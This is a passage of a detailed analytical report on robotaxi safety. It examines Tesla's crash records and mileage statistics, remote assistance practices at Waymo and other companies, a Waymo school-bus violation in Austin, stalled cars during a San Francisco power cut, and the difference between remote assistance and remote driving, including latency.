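| June, Austin | An SUV in a parking lot reversed into the Tesla | Yes, though one field in Tesla's filing lists its own car as "Backing" |
| June, Austin | An SUV changing lanes hit another car and then the Tesla, which was waiting at a red light | Yes |
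| June, Dallas | A parked vehicle reversed into the Tesla, which was parked in an alley | Yes |

Two of the six crashes, in Houston and Dallas, show that Elluswamy's statement about stationary cars was wrong. Tesla could blame the Houston crash on a person rather than the software, but that person worked for Tesla. It could not say the same of the Dallas crash, which resembled one in September 2025, when an Austin car turned into a parking lot entrance and hit a metal chain at 6 mph. Neither of the 2026 crashes injured anyone. If "notable" means an injury or serious damage, the claim of "zero notable incidents" is true for May and June.

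Even a true count of zero notable incidents would only put an upper limit on the incident rate. If incidents happen at random, at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which drops to 5% when *rn* is about 3. Zero incidents in *n* miles therefore gives 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. For 380,000 miles, the limit is about one incident per 127,000 miles, and the record cannot rule out any rate below that.

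EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that, by Tesla's own count, people driving Teslas by hand crash about once every 963,000 miles. That figure covers different roads and may not match whatever "notable" means, so it is only a rough comparison. Robotaxis exactly as safe as those drivers would have a 67% chance of driving 380,000 miles without an incident, and robotaxis that crashed five times as often would still have a 14% chance. To show with 95% confidence that its robotaxis were at least as safe as those drivers, Tesla would need about 2.9 million miles without an incident.

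Tesla announced on September 3 that its Robotaxi fleet had reached one million miles, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). That implies roughly 14,000 miles a day since late July, or about 70 per car for a fleet of 200, which is believable. Tesla does not break the total down by city, so outsiders cannot tell whether, for example, Dallas is harder for the cars than Austin.

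Crashes also rose. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Motorhead, a pseudonymous blogger who is very critical of Tesla, estimates nearly two million driverless miles through September, which implies that crashes per mile fell, though he presents the numbers as a decline in safety. There were six to nine reported crashes in the first 380,000 miles, depending on how many of July's came after the earnings call, or one every 42,000 to 63,000 miles. There were 15 to 18 in the next 1.6 million or so, or about one every 90,000 to 105,000 miles.

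These rates include crashes that other drivers caused, so they don't show that the software improved. They also aren't useful for ranking companies. NHTSA has warned that its crash data do not adjust for fleet size or mileage. Waymo, for example, filed 46 monthly reports for June, but it had nearly 3,900 cars.

In September, a Tesla carrying two riders in Dallas drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph, and one rider alleged that they had sought medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. Tesla's report falls into the federal category for a minor injury with hospitalization. Motorhead writes that the crash required hospitalization, which is a stronger claim than the rider's allegation supports.

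If this was the only notable incident in nearly two million miles, the same statistical method gives an upper limit on the incident rate of about one per 400,000 miles. September's record is therefore better evidence of safety than July's, even though July's had no such incidents. Neither record shows how the cars would perform without human help, because remote staff were available throughout and sometimes drove.

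### Other ways to empty the seat

Nuro, which makes driving software, announced on November 24, 2026 that it had begun testing on public roads in the San Francisco Bay Area with nobody in the driver's seat. Lucid builds the cars, and Uber will offer the rides. GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) reports that employees will ride first and that the partners expect to admit the public in early 2027, though they had earlier aimed to carry customers before the end of 2026. Tesla had its first paying riders within weeks of the first sightings of its empty cars.

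Nuro still had safety operators in its Houston cars when it made the announcement. Tesla has done the reverse, with empty cars in Texas and safety drivers in California. Removing the driver is easier in Texas than in California, so Nuro's sequence suggests that a company's readiness in a particular city can matter more than how permissive the law is.

Since April 2026, California has required companies to test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to offer a commercial service. The earlier rules had no such steps. Ordinary cars must cover at least 50,000 miles in each testing phase, and heavy trucks 500,000, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Vehicles that stay below 25 mph need only 10,000 miles with a driver, and truck makers have to cover only 100,000 of each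 500,000 miles inside the state, according to the California State Assembly.

By the rule of three, 500,000 miles without a crash would rule out only crash rates above one per 167,000 miles for a truck fleet, and 10,000 miles without a crash would rule out only rates above one per 3,300 miles for a slow shuttle. It is reasonable to require more miles of heavy trucks because they can do far more harm in a crash than cars, but ten times the distance still leaves a substantial chance of crashes later.

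Tesla had logged 562 test miles in California since 2016, against more than 13 million for Waymo, EVXL reported in February 2026. Tesla also has about 657 cars with safety drivers carrying passengers in the Bay Area. It runs them under a state charter-transport permit (EVwire, 2026), and their miles evidently do not go into the test log. At 75 miles a day each, those cars would cover 50,000 miles in about a day, so distance is hardly what keeps Tesla from a driverless permit. To make the miles count, Tesla would have to drive them under the state's testing permit and meet its reporting requirements, which include reporting each system failure that made a test driver take over.

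### Putting a person back

Companies sometimes put a person back in the vehicle after removing the safety driver. Aurora, which automates long-haul trucks, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with an empty driver's seat in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer in the seat at the request of Paccar, the truck's manufacturer, which cited prototype parts in the vehicle. Aurora maintained that the truck did not need the observer, whose job did not include driving. Alvarez lists one crash report from Aurora for June 2026, but the count does not show whether an observer was still in the cab.

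An observer in the driver's seat makes a company's mileage hard to interpret. The observer would presumably grab the wheel if the truck were about to hit something, whatever their official role. If so, the miles are closer to supervised testing than to driverless operation, even if the observer never touches the wheel.

Regulators can also require a safety driver. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test vehicle in California hit a centre divider and a traffic sign. Tiny rounding errors had triggered a false signal that the car had lost track of its location. The ADS shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. A level 4 system should have brought the car to a safe stop, and a safety driver might have had just enough time to take over. The California DMV revoked the company's permit, then reinstated it in late 2022 on condition that a safety driver was on board.

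At the time, the department's only formal penalty was suspending or revoking a permit. The April 2026 rules let it order a test driver or support employee back into the cars while the permit stays in force. To get the order lifted, the company must submit data showing how it fixed the problem.

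## Remote assistance: people who advise the vehicle

When a robotaxi has no employee on board and no crew following it, the only people who can help it within seconds work remotely, often in another state. Most companies limit these staff to remote assistance, which means advising the automated driving system (ADS) while it drives. California's 2026 rules define a remote assistant in much the same way, according to the California State Assembly. They also include alerting the ADS that it needs to fall back to a safe stop, which sounds closer to supervision.

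The most detailed accounts of the job are the replies to Senator Markey, who wrote to seven companies on February 3, 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, replied for the trucking company Aurora. Waymo's reply came from Ryan McNamara, its head of operations. The writers were company officials addressing a critic, and they chose what to leave out. Their letters are good evidence of the procedures the companies have adopted but weaker evidence of how well those procedures work.

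### One request from start to finish

Suppose a Waymo car turns into a narrow street and finds a removal van double-parked with its ramp down. The ADS can detect the van but cannot determine whether it is about to leave, so it sends a request for help. According to McNamara, it may send one even when it could confidently proceed, because Waymo treats a human's advice as an extra safeguard. The ADS keeps driving or keeps the car stopped while it waits.

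Waymo's software then looks for an available agent certified for that type of request. For the simplest requests, the agent checks whether the car is empty or clean, while harder ones require proposing a path around an obstacle. An agent's account gives access only to the tools that the agent has passed a test on, so someone certified to check for litter cannot propose a path.

The agent looks at the scene and replies, and the effect of the reply depends on the company. A Waymo agent supplies a fact or suggests a path. At Motional, another robotaxi developer, the car typically stops first and sends the agent a plan. The agent approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area. At May Mobility, a Michigan company that provides automated transit, agents can approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's "pre-approved driving behavior". This approval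 lets the ADS do something it would not have done by default, although the ADS must still judge the manoeuvre safe at that moment.

The ADS then compares the agent's reply with what its sensors detect. McNamara pointed Markey to a video in which a Waymo car receives a suggested route, detects a cyclist who will soon be in the way, and waits. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make room, the agent proposes merging again, and the car merges. Waymo chose the example, so it shows only that the check can work. McNamara also wrote that Waymo verifies in every software release that the ADS refuses unsafe paths. After helping a car, the agent returns to a common pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

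The whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the signal delay is a small part of that. McNamara added that the ADS resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. This is plausible, since a removal van, for example, can drive off in the meantime. McNamara's statement does not show how often an agent's answer changed what a car did, and all seven companies declined to give Markey that figure.

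Waymo's staffing limits how much help its agents can give. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time and, each week, more than four million miles and more than 400,000 rides. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 agent-hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride, even if no agent is ever idle. If the cars averaged 20 mph, agents could attend to them for at most about 6% of their driving time. Seventy agents are too few to supervise the fleet continuously, but they could still give advice often, since five 20-second answers per ride would fit within their available time.

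Companies also have to plan for unanswered requests. Interiano wrote that a missing reply should not affect a truck's safety, and that the truck would do something like pull off the freeway. Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over if they cannot keep a stable connection. Motional's cars stop in a safe position and wait, and the company may send someone. These plans are reasonable for a lone vehicle but do little to address what happens to the traffic behind it.

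### Who the agents are

Six of the seven companies told Markey that their remote staff do not drive the vehicles. Tesla, the seventh, lets its staff drive them at low speed, as a last resort in rare cases. The other six differ considerably in how they run their operations.

| Company | Where the agents work | Training and checks | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Separate test for each type of request; recertification every six months; outside audit in 2025 | About nine hours, with overlaps |
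| Zoox | Several US centres | Training to California's rules; regular tests and audits; supervisors watch in real time | Regular breaks; no hours given |
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Coursework, shadowing and assisted practice; company records sessions | 12 hours, three or four days a week |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | Simulator, then live vehicles off public roads, then supervised work on them; company records agents' screens | 7 hours 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
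| Motional | Las Vegas | About 60 days, including closed-course practice; supervisors on site | No hours given |
| Nuro | US centres, cities not given | Qualification programme; regular drug tests; logs for review | Fatigue programme; no hours given |

About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines, which has drawn objections over their driving licences. The most senior agents, the Event Response Team, all work in the United States. They deal with collisions, talk to police and riders, and arrange towing. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, and the child reported minor injuries. The ADS did the braking. An agent in Novi, Michigan, became involved after the collision, calling 911 and later giving the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

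Waymo and Zoox describe how their remote staff monitor vehicles differently. McNamara wrote that Waymo's agents do not continuously monitor a vehicle or group of vehicles. Christopher Nalevanko, Zoox's general counsel, wrote that the company's "TeleGuidance" staff monitor its robotaxis and give guidance when asked. SAE International counts watching the road as part of driving, so if Zoox's cars relied on remote staff to spot hazards, those staff would be doing part of the driving. Nalevanko seems to rule that out, since he also wrote that they are not "in the loop" until the ADS sends a request. They probably monitor the fleet as a dispatcher would, tracking where the cars are and whether any are stuck.

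Even that kind of monitoring could be useful. A car whose software has misread a situation may never request help, because it has detected nothing wrong, and agents who only answer requests would not learn of the problem. Waymo does look for such cases by other means. It found the first of its 2025 school bus violations through "field monitoring", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed. Finding a violation this way lets engineers correct the software, but it may be too late to help the car involved.

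A remote agent who answers separate questions has an easier job, in one respect, than a safety driver, who must stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. The agent's errors are more likely to come from haste or fatigue. Aurora's 12-hour shifts seem long compared with May Mobility's, even with breaks away from the desk. Waymo measures its agents by "correctness and handling time" and withdraws their certification immediately after a mistake. Measuring handling time makes sense when cars are waiting in traffic, but it also rewards quick answers, and Waymo has not published an error rate that would show whether those answers are correct.

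The outside audit doesn't fill that gap. TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, visited a Waymo centre for several days and checked its training and practice against AVSC's guidance for remote assistance. McNamara wrote that the auditors confirmed Waymo followed it. Aurora says it led AVSC's work on the definitions, so companies helped write the standard that auditors now apply to them. Such an audit can establish that Waymo trains its agents as it claims to, but not that an agent will answer a particular question correctly.

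Samuel Wempe, who replied for Motional, came closest to giving a performance figure. He said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of the company's remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. He presented this as progress, and it may well be, but these percentages don't show how the total number of interactions changed. The number involving obstacles would have fallen by 93% if the total had stayed flat, but would not have changed if the total had grown fifteenfold. Motional's cars also typically operate with a person on board, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, so the company's remote operation is hard to compare with Waymo's.

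### A wrong answer in Austin

All the companies assured Markey that the ADS would ignore dangerous advice. A case from Austin, Texas, is the best public test of that assurance.

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo Jaguar was heading east on East Oltorf Street. A school bus heading west had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street is undivided, and Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and stay stopped. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the sequence of events based on video.

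The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane next to the Waymo. The ADS sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another driver passed in the same lane, an agent in Novi replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the driver behind did the same. Nobody was hurt.

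The correct answer was yes. The NTSB has not explained the mistake, but poor visibility is an unlikely reason because the morning was clear and the road was dry. Four drivers had already passed the bus by the time the agent replied, which may have made the bus's signals look inactive. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so "No" could mean that the agent doubted either one.

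Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered old information. Neither seems a likely explanation, because the agent was in Michigan and the bus was standing still with its arms out, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have changed what the agent saw. The office's remaining question, why the car followed the advice, is much better.

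Software can reject a bad path fairly easily. If an agent suggests a route through a cyclist, the sensors detect the cyclist and the ADS can reject the route, whatever the reason for the agent's mistake. An agent's answer to a factual question is harder to check, because the ADS often requests one when its own evidence is inconclusive.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ADS estimates a 50% chance that the bus signals are active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. If an agent answers "No", Bayes' rule lowers that chance to 1%. If the ADS had started at 90%, the answer would lower it to about 8%. If it had started at 99.9%, it would still be more than 90% sure that the agent was wrong, but a system that sure would seldom need to ask. An ADS that weighs advice sensibly will therefore accept nearly all the wrong answers to the questions it most needs help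 with.

Better rules for acting on an agent's answer could still protect against a wrong one. Waiting needlessly behind a bus for a minute does very little harm, while passing one as children cross could kill someone, so even a 1% chance that the signals are active may be a good reason to keep waiting. Waymo could also require two agents to agree before a car moves off. If two agents each erred once in 100 answers and their mistakes were independent, both would err once in 10,000. But they would be looking at the same video, so the real gain would be smaller.

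The sensors that detect pedestrians were still working and the ADS could still have braked, so the case does not show that an agent can steer a Waymo into a child. But the law requires drivers to stop because braking after a child steps out from in front of a bus can come too late.

Software had caused earlier violations. After an update in August 2025, a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to make room. Waymo told NHTSA that it knew of 12 citations linked to this fault, all between September 25 and November 14. It finished updating all 3,067 affected cars on November 17 and filed a recall in December. The new software prioritises staying stopped when a bus has its lights flashing or its arm out. This works only if the ADS has recognised the lights or the arm, and on East Oltorf Street, eight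 weeks after the update was finished, the ADS sent an agent a question about them.

The violations continued after the update, which suggests Waymo had not found every cause. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. NHTSA plans to determine what caused the later incidents, and its findings may show whether remote agents had a part in others.

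Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and police do not cite every violation. The last case the NTSB is known to have taken up happened on March 25, also in Austin, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

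The NTSB has so far released only a preliminary report on the January case, dated March 3, 2026, which does not name a probable cause. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the agency's findings. The NTSB recorded the agent's wrong answer and what the car did next, but it has not yet decided how much the agent, the prompt or the software contributed. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, so it is likely to appear in 2027 or early 2028.

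### The San Francisco power cut

The agent in the Austin case responded promptly but gave the wrong answer. During the San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025, agents could not respond quickly enough.

The power cut began with a fire at a substation. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's cars had few hold-ups at first, but as the cut continued into the evening they met more dark traffic lights and sent more requests for confirmation, which overloaded the remote staff. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported from a city hearing the following March that the cars idled while they waited for replies.

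Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times during the December power outage in San Francisco, according to the California State Assembly. The figure counts stops, and one car can stop several times, but KQED and others reported it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo had about 3,000 cars across all its cities at the time, so 1,500 separate cars in San Francisco would have been half the fleet. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* traces the number to Waymo's data and correctly describes it as stoppages.

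Most of these stops ended without anyone retrieving the car. Waymo knew of 62 manual retrievals, while SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, put the number at 63 or more, or about one for every 25 long stops. First responders moved at least two of the cars.

A few badly placed cars did most of the known harm. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. These incidents would not appear in a record of crashes. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and that one of them waited on hold for 53 minutes.

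The failure is easier to understand as a queueing problem than as a lack of driving skill. If a fleet sends an average of 100 requests a minute, each for its own reason, the number will typically vary by about ten (the square root of 100), so staff who can answer 130 a minute will almost never fall behind. A power cut removes that margin because hundreds of cars have the same trouble at once. If requests rise to 160 a minute and staff still answer 130, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After half an hour, 900 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait about seven minutes. The stopped cars also hold up traffic, which probably creates more awkward situations and more requests.

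These figures are made up, but they show how about 70 agents could be plenty for 3,000 cars on an ordinary day and far too few on December 20. McNamara's statement that the ADS resolves most requests before anyone answers may be true in a normal week, but on the night of the power cut a great many cars evidently did not resolve their requests in two minutes.

Nalevanko described how Zoox would deal with such a queue. The company tracks how busy its remote staff are and, when they have too much to do, can call in more, move sessions to another centre or put fewer robotaxis on the road. Waymo took a similar step later in the evening, when it told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). It might have avoided many of the stops if it had done this when the queue began to grow. Zoox's method has not been tested in an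 emergency of this size.

The power cut showed that Waymo's cars depended on people to keep moving. The cars can treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, and Waymo explained the confirmation requests as a precaution, but a car that stops and waits when it cannot get confirmation still depends on it for service. The stopped cars also affected people who had never ordered a Waymo.

Waymo's first remedy was to reduce how often its cars request remote help. Within days, it announced a software update that would let the cars cross dark junctions more decisively, as Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) also reported. The update should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. Whether it makes the cars safer overall depends on how often agents caught mistakes, which Waymo has not disclosed.

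At the hearing on March 2, 2026, Waymo's incident response manager, Sam Cooper, told the city's supervisors that the company had also revised its procedures for power cuts and improved its ability to add staff during large incidents. Waymo had set up a form of triage to decide which problems to handle first, and had given its emergency line's dispatchers more training. Triage could help with jams like the one in December, when robotaxis blocked one another. Stanford CIS had pointed out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is hard when each request goes to whichever agent is available.

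Cooper could not tell the supervisors how many staff Waymo had added, and according to SFCTA the company would not give the ratio of remote staff to cars or how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The refusal to give the ratio is puzzling, because Waymo had published the figures for it two weeks earlier. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected to relying on agents in the Philippines during a local emergency. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, replied that their location "had no implications" for the power cut. He was probably right, since a queue depends mainly on how many agents are working and how quickly they answer. A better question would have been how many agents Waymo had available that night.

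The city's emergency and fire departments also asked Waymo to connect its software to their "avoid the area" notices, so its cars would stay away from emergencies. Cooper would not commit to that at the hearing. Firefighters can ask Waymo's remote staff to move a stalled car, but the fire department's deputy chief, Patrick Rabbitt, said firefighters cannot always get through and the staff sometimes cannot move the car. Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor who studies automated vehicles, concluded in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should set rules for how companies use remote operations. Since July 1, 2026, California has required companies to answer emergency responders' calls within 30 seconds.

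Waymo had another traffic breakdown in San Francisco on July 4, 2026, according to KQED, and Mahmood sent the company a letter of inquiry about it. The number of requests Waymo's agents received that day, and how long the cars waited for answers, would show whether the new staffing arrangements had worked.

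## Remote driving and the line between advice and control

Among the companies that answered Senator Markey, only Tesla lets its remote staff drive the car as well as advise it. A remote driver's mistake affects the car at once, whereas the automated driving system (ADS) has a chance to reject an adviser's mistake before the car acts on it. Some tools are hard to classify as advice or control because they let a person choose a car's path or make a stopped car move.

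### The two definitions

Section 3.23 of SAE International's J3016 defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle so that it can continue its trip when its automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage. The ADS still performs the whole driving task. Section 3.24 defines remote driving as performing part or all of the driving task in real time from a distance, including steering, braking, accelerating and changing gear. A remote driver watches the road and can overrule the ADS.

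The California DMV's 2026 rules follow this closely. A "remote assistant" gives information or advice, and may give the vehicle "revised goals and/or tasks". A "remote driver" is anyone outside the driver's seat who performs "part or all" of the driving task in real time.

The driving task includes planning manoeuvres, so someone who tells a car to pass a parked van on the left has arguably performed part of it. SAE International gives an example that counts as assistance, in which someone gives a car stuck at roadworks a new path and the ADS follows it. California's definitions have no such example, so the distinction between remote driving and assistance depends on the words "real time".

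One practical test that fits both definitions is whether the car would brake for a child who runs into the road just after the remote person sends an instruction and looks away. If it would, the ADS is driving. If the car would hit the child because it depended on the person to watch the road, the person was doing part of the driving.

### Five hard cases

Approving a plan, as Motional's agents do, is the easiest case to classify. Samuel Wempe wrote that the company's ADS rechecks its surroundings as it carries out the plan and does not proceed if something is in the way, so it performs the driving task throughout. May Mobility's ADS also performs the driving task throughout. An agent's approval can widen what the vehicle may do, but the ADS can still reject, adjust or delay the manoeuvre. The agents' role is similar to that of a police officer who waves a motorist through a red light, since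 the motorist is still driving.

Drawing a path comes closer to control. When a Waymo or Zoox employee suggests a route around an obstacle, they have planned a manoeuvre. The ADS still steers along the route, sets the speed, watches for cyclists and can reject the suggestion, so under SAE International's roadworks example the ADS is driving. That would change if an agent drew a few metres of path every second and the car followed each piece at once, because the agent would effectively be steering. Waymo's agents return to a common pool after each reply, which makes such continuous guidance unlikely.

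Tesla's "nudge" is a borderline case. Karen Steakley, Tesla's director of public policy, described it to Markey as a short, low-speed move forwards or backwards, and listed it among "discrete vehicle commands" such as unlocking the doors. If the ADS checks that the space is clear and would stop for someone stepping into it, the nudge is a revised task and the ADS is driving. If the car just rolls the set distance, the operator has judged the gap and moved the car, which is remote driving, however brief. A reverse nudge may also involve a change of gear, which both definitions count as driving when a person does it in real time. Steakley did not explain which system detects obstacles during a nudge.

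Waymo has a tool that raises the same question. According to McNamara, a specially trained agent could "prompt" a car stopped in a lane of a fast road to move fully onto the shoulder. The car would move forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training. McNamara described it right after saying that no one at Waymo could start driving a car remotely.

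That statement is right if the ADS monitors the road during the move and can reject it. But if a car stopped short of the shoulder because its sensors had failed, the agent would have to watch the road instead, and Waymo would be driving the car remotely, at less than normal walking speed.

Tesla's direct control is plainly remote driving, because the operator performs the driving task by steering, braking and accelerating. Steakley wrote that operators may take "direct vehicle control" as a last resort, after every other intervention has failed. They can take over only at 2 mph or less, the ADS must grant them access, and the car enforces a maximum speed of 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter she wrote that direct input can begin only from a stationary position, a slightly stricter rule. Gizmodo's *Tesla Goes Ahead and Admits Its Robotaxis Are Sometimes Fully Human-Controlled* is blunt but accurate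 for the periods when an operator has direct control.

A remotely driven car would have no clear status in California because it fits neither the DMV's definition of "autonomous mode" nor that of "conventional mode". A car is in autonomous mode when the ADS is performing the driving task, and in conventional mode when a driver in the driver's seat is controlling it. The gap has little practical effect on Tesla for now because it does not run driverless cars there.

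### What a delay costs

Latency is the delay in sending a signal between the vehicle and a remote person. McNamara put Waymo's median one-way latency at about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 25 mph travels 1.7 metres in 150 milliseconds and 2.8 metres in 250.

The human part of the exchange takes much longer. If an agent needs five seconds to look at a scene and answer, a car that kept moving at 25 mph would travel about 56 metres. Using an agent in the Philippines instead of Michigan would add about a fifth of a second to the round trip, equal to 4% of the five seconds.

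A remote driver's response is delayed while the video reaches the driver, the driver reacts, and the command travels back. The table is based on an assumed delay of 150 milliseconds each way, a one-second reaction time and braking at 0.7 g. Tesla has not published its latency, so the table uses Waymo's US figure instead.

| Speed | Distance covered in 150 ms | In 250 ms | During the round trip and reaction (1.3 s) | Total distance to stop |
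|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.13 m | 0.22 m | 1.2 m | 1.2 m |
| 10 mph | 0.67 m | 1.1 m | 5.8 m | 7.3 m |
| 25 mph | 1.7 m | 2.8 m | 14.5 m | 23.6 m |

At 10 mph, the round-trip signal delay adds only 1.3 metres to the stopping distance, and most of the rest is distance covered while the driver reacts. A remote driver braking at low speed is therefore not much worse off than someone in the driver's seat, provided the video is good enough to show the hazard.

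Steering is more sensitive to delay, because a driver constantly makes small corrections and needs to see the effect of each one. If the picture is late, the driver keeps correcting an error that the car has already fixed, and the car begins to weave. In a simple model, the driver corrects in proportion to the error visible on the screen, so that d*x*/d*t* = −*k* · *x*(*t* − *τ*), where *x* is the car's distance from its intended line, *k* is how strongly the driver corrects, and *τ* is the total delay. The car returns smoothly to its line only if *kτ* is at most 1/*e*, or about 0.37. Above π/2, or about 1.57, each swing is wider than the last.

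If a driver in the car has a total delay of 0.2 seconds when making these small corrections, and a remote driver has 0.5 seconds, the longer delay lowers the strongest correction that avoids weaving from about 1.8 per second to 0.74. The remote driver can therefore steer only about 40% as strongly, which is tolerable on an empty street but not when a van pulls out.

Neumeier and colleagues tested 28 people in a driving simulator for *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving?* (2019) and found that driving was already worse at a latency of about 300 milliseconds. Waymo's one-way US figure, doubled for a round trip, is the same. Markey's office cites the experiment as evidence that such a delay can make remote driving dangerous. That goes somewhat further than the result, since worse driving in a simulator does not show how often a real car would crash, especially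 at 10 mph.

Delay matters less for advice than for remote driving, because much of the advice stays true for longer. A lane closed by cones will probably still be closed five seconds later, and the ADS can respond to anything else that has changed. McNamara wrote that Waymo does not use remote requests to avoid collisions in real time. An answer that took five seconds would come too late for that, wherever the agent was.

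Markey's office nevertheless argues that "every second — or millisecond — counts" when a car in danger needs guidance. That would be right if a company relied on its agents for such guidance, but none of the seven described doing so. The office's stronger point is that no research or federal standard has identified the latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. Delays can matter because some facts go out of date quickly, such as whether a school bus has switched on its lights.

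The delays the companies reported vary widely. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds one way, with a worst case of 500, and Nuro reported 200. Zoox's worst case was 333. At Motional, signals took 300 milliseconds from the car to the agent and 80 from the agent to the car, presumably because video takes longer to send than an instruction. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The omission matters little for Aurora, whose staff cannot drive its trucks, and most for Tesla, the only one of the seven companies where the delay directly affects a person's steering.

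California now requires companies to state their average and maximum latency in the safety case for driverless testing, and to explain how they tested that their operations can cope with it. A similar rule in Texas would produce the latency figures that are missing for Tesla.

### Crashes with a remote operator at the controls

Motorhead counted five crashes by November 2026 in which a Tesla remote operator was driving. The narratives Tesla filed with NHTSA largely support the count. The first two crashes became public only when Tesla lifted its redactions in May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* includes the account of the July 2025 crash, and *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) includes those of the two August 2026 crashes. Platform Aeronaut, which republishes the federal records, has the other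 two accounts in full.

| Crash | What happened | Speed | Distance covered in 300 ms | Operator field in Tesla's filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not go forward. The operator turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph | 1.1 m | Not marked as remote |
| January 2026, Austin | A monitor asked for help with navigation. The operator drove straight into a construction barricade | 9 mph | 1.2 m | "None" |
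| May 2026, Houston | The car was stuck in a dead end. It went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump | 2 mph | 0.27 m | "Remote (Commercial / Test)" |
| August 2026, Dallas | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. The operator moved it forward and touched the SUV | 0.4 mph | 0.05 m | "Remote (Commercial / Test)" |
| August 2026, Austin | The operator was driving through an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster, and hit the dumpster | 1 mph | 0.13 m | "Remote (Commercial / Test)" |

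The July 2025 crash caused a minor injury, presumably to the safety monitor, since there were no passengers. The other four caused only property damage. All five crashes happened below Tesla's 10 mph limit, including the two that came before Steakley described that limit to Markey.

Four of the five narratives put a remote human at the controls. Motorhead writes that all five do, but the Houston narrative is less explicit. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395* (2026), Tesla wrote that the ADS "was being supported remotely" when the car entered the slope, and that a "remote assistance operator" was recovering the vehicle when it hit the stump. Tesla gives its remote staff the same title whether they are advising a car or steering it, so the title doesn't show which this person was doing. The clearest evidence that they were driving is that Tesla filled in the operator field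 as remote, for the first time, in that report.

Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026) lists the operator type for the January crash as "None", although Tesla's narrative describes a teleoperator taking control. Before the Houston filing, a search of the operator field for remote drivers would have missed both earlier crashes. Tesla has marked remote drivers in that field for the three crashes since then, which is an improvement.

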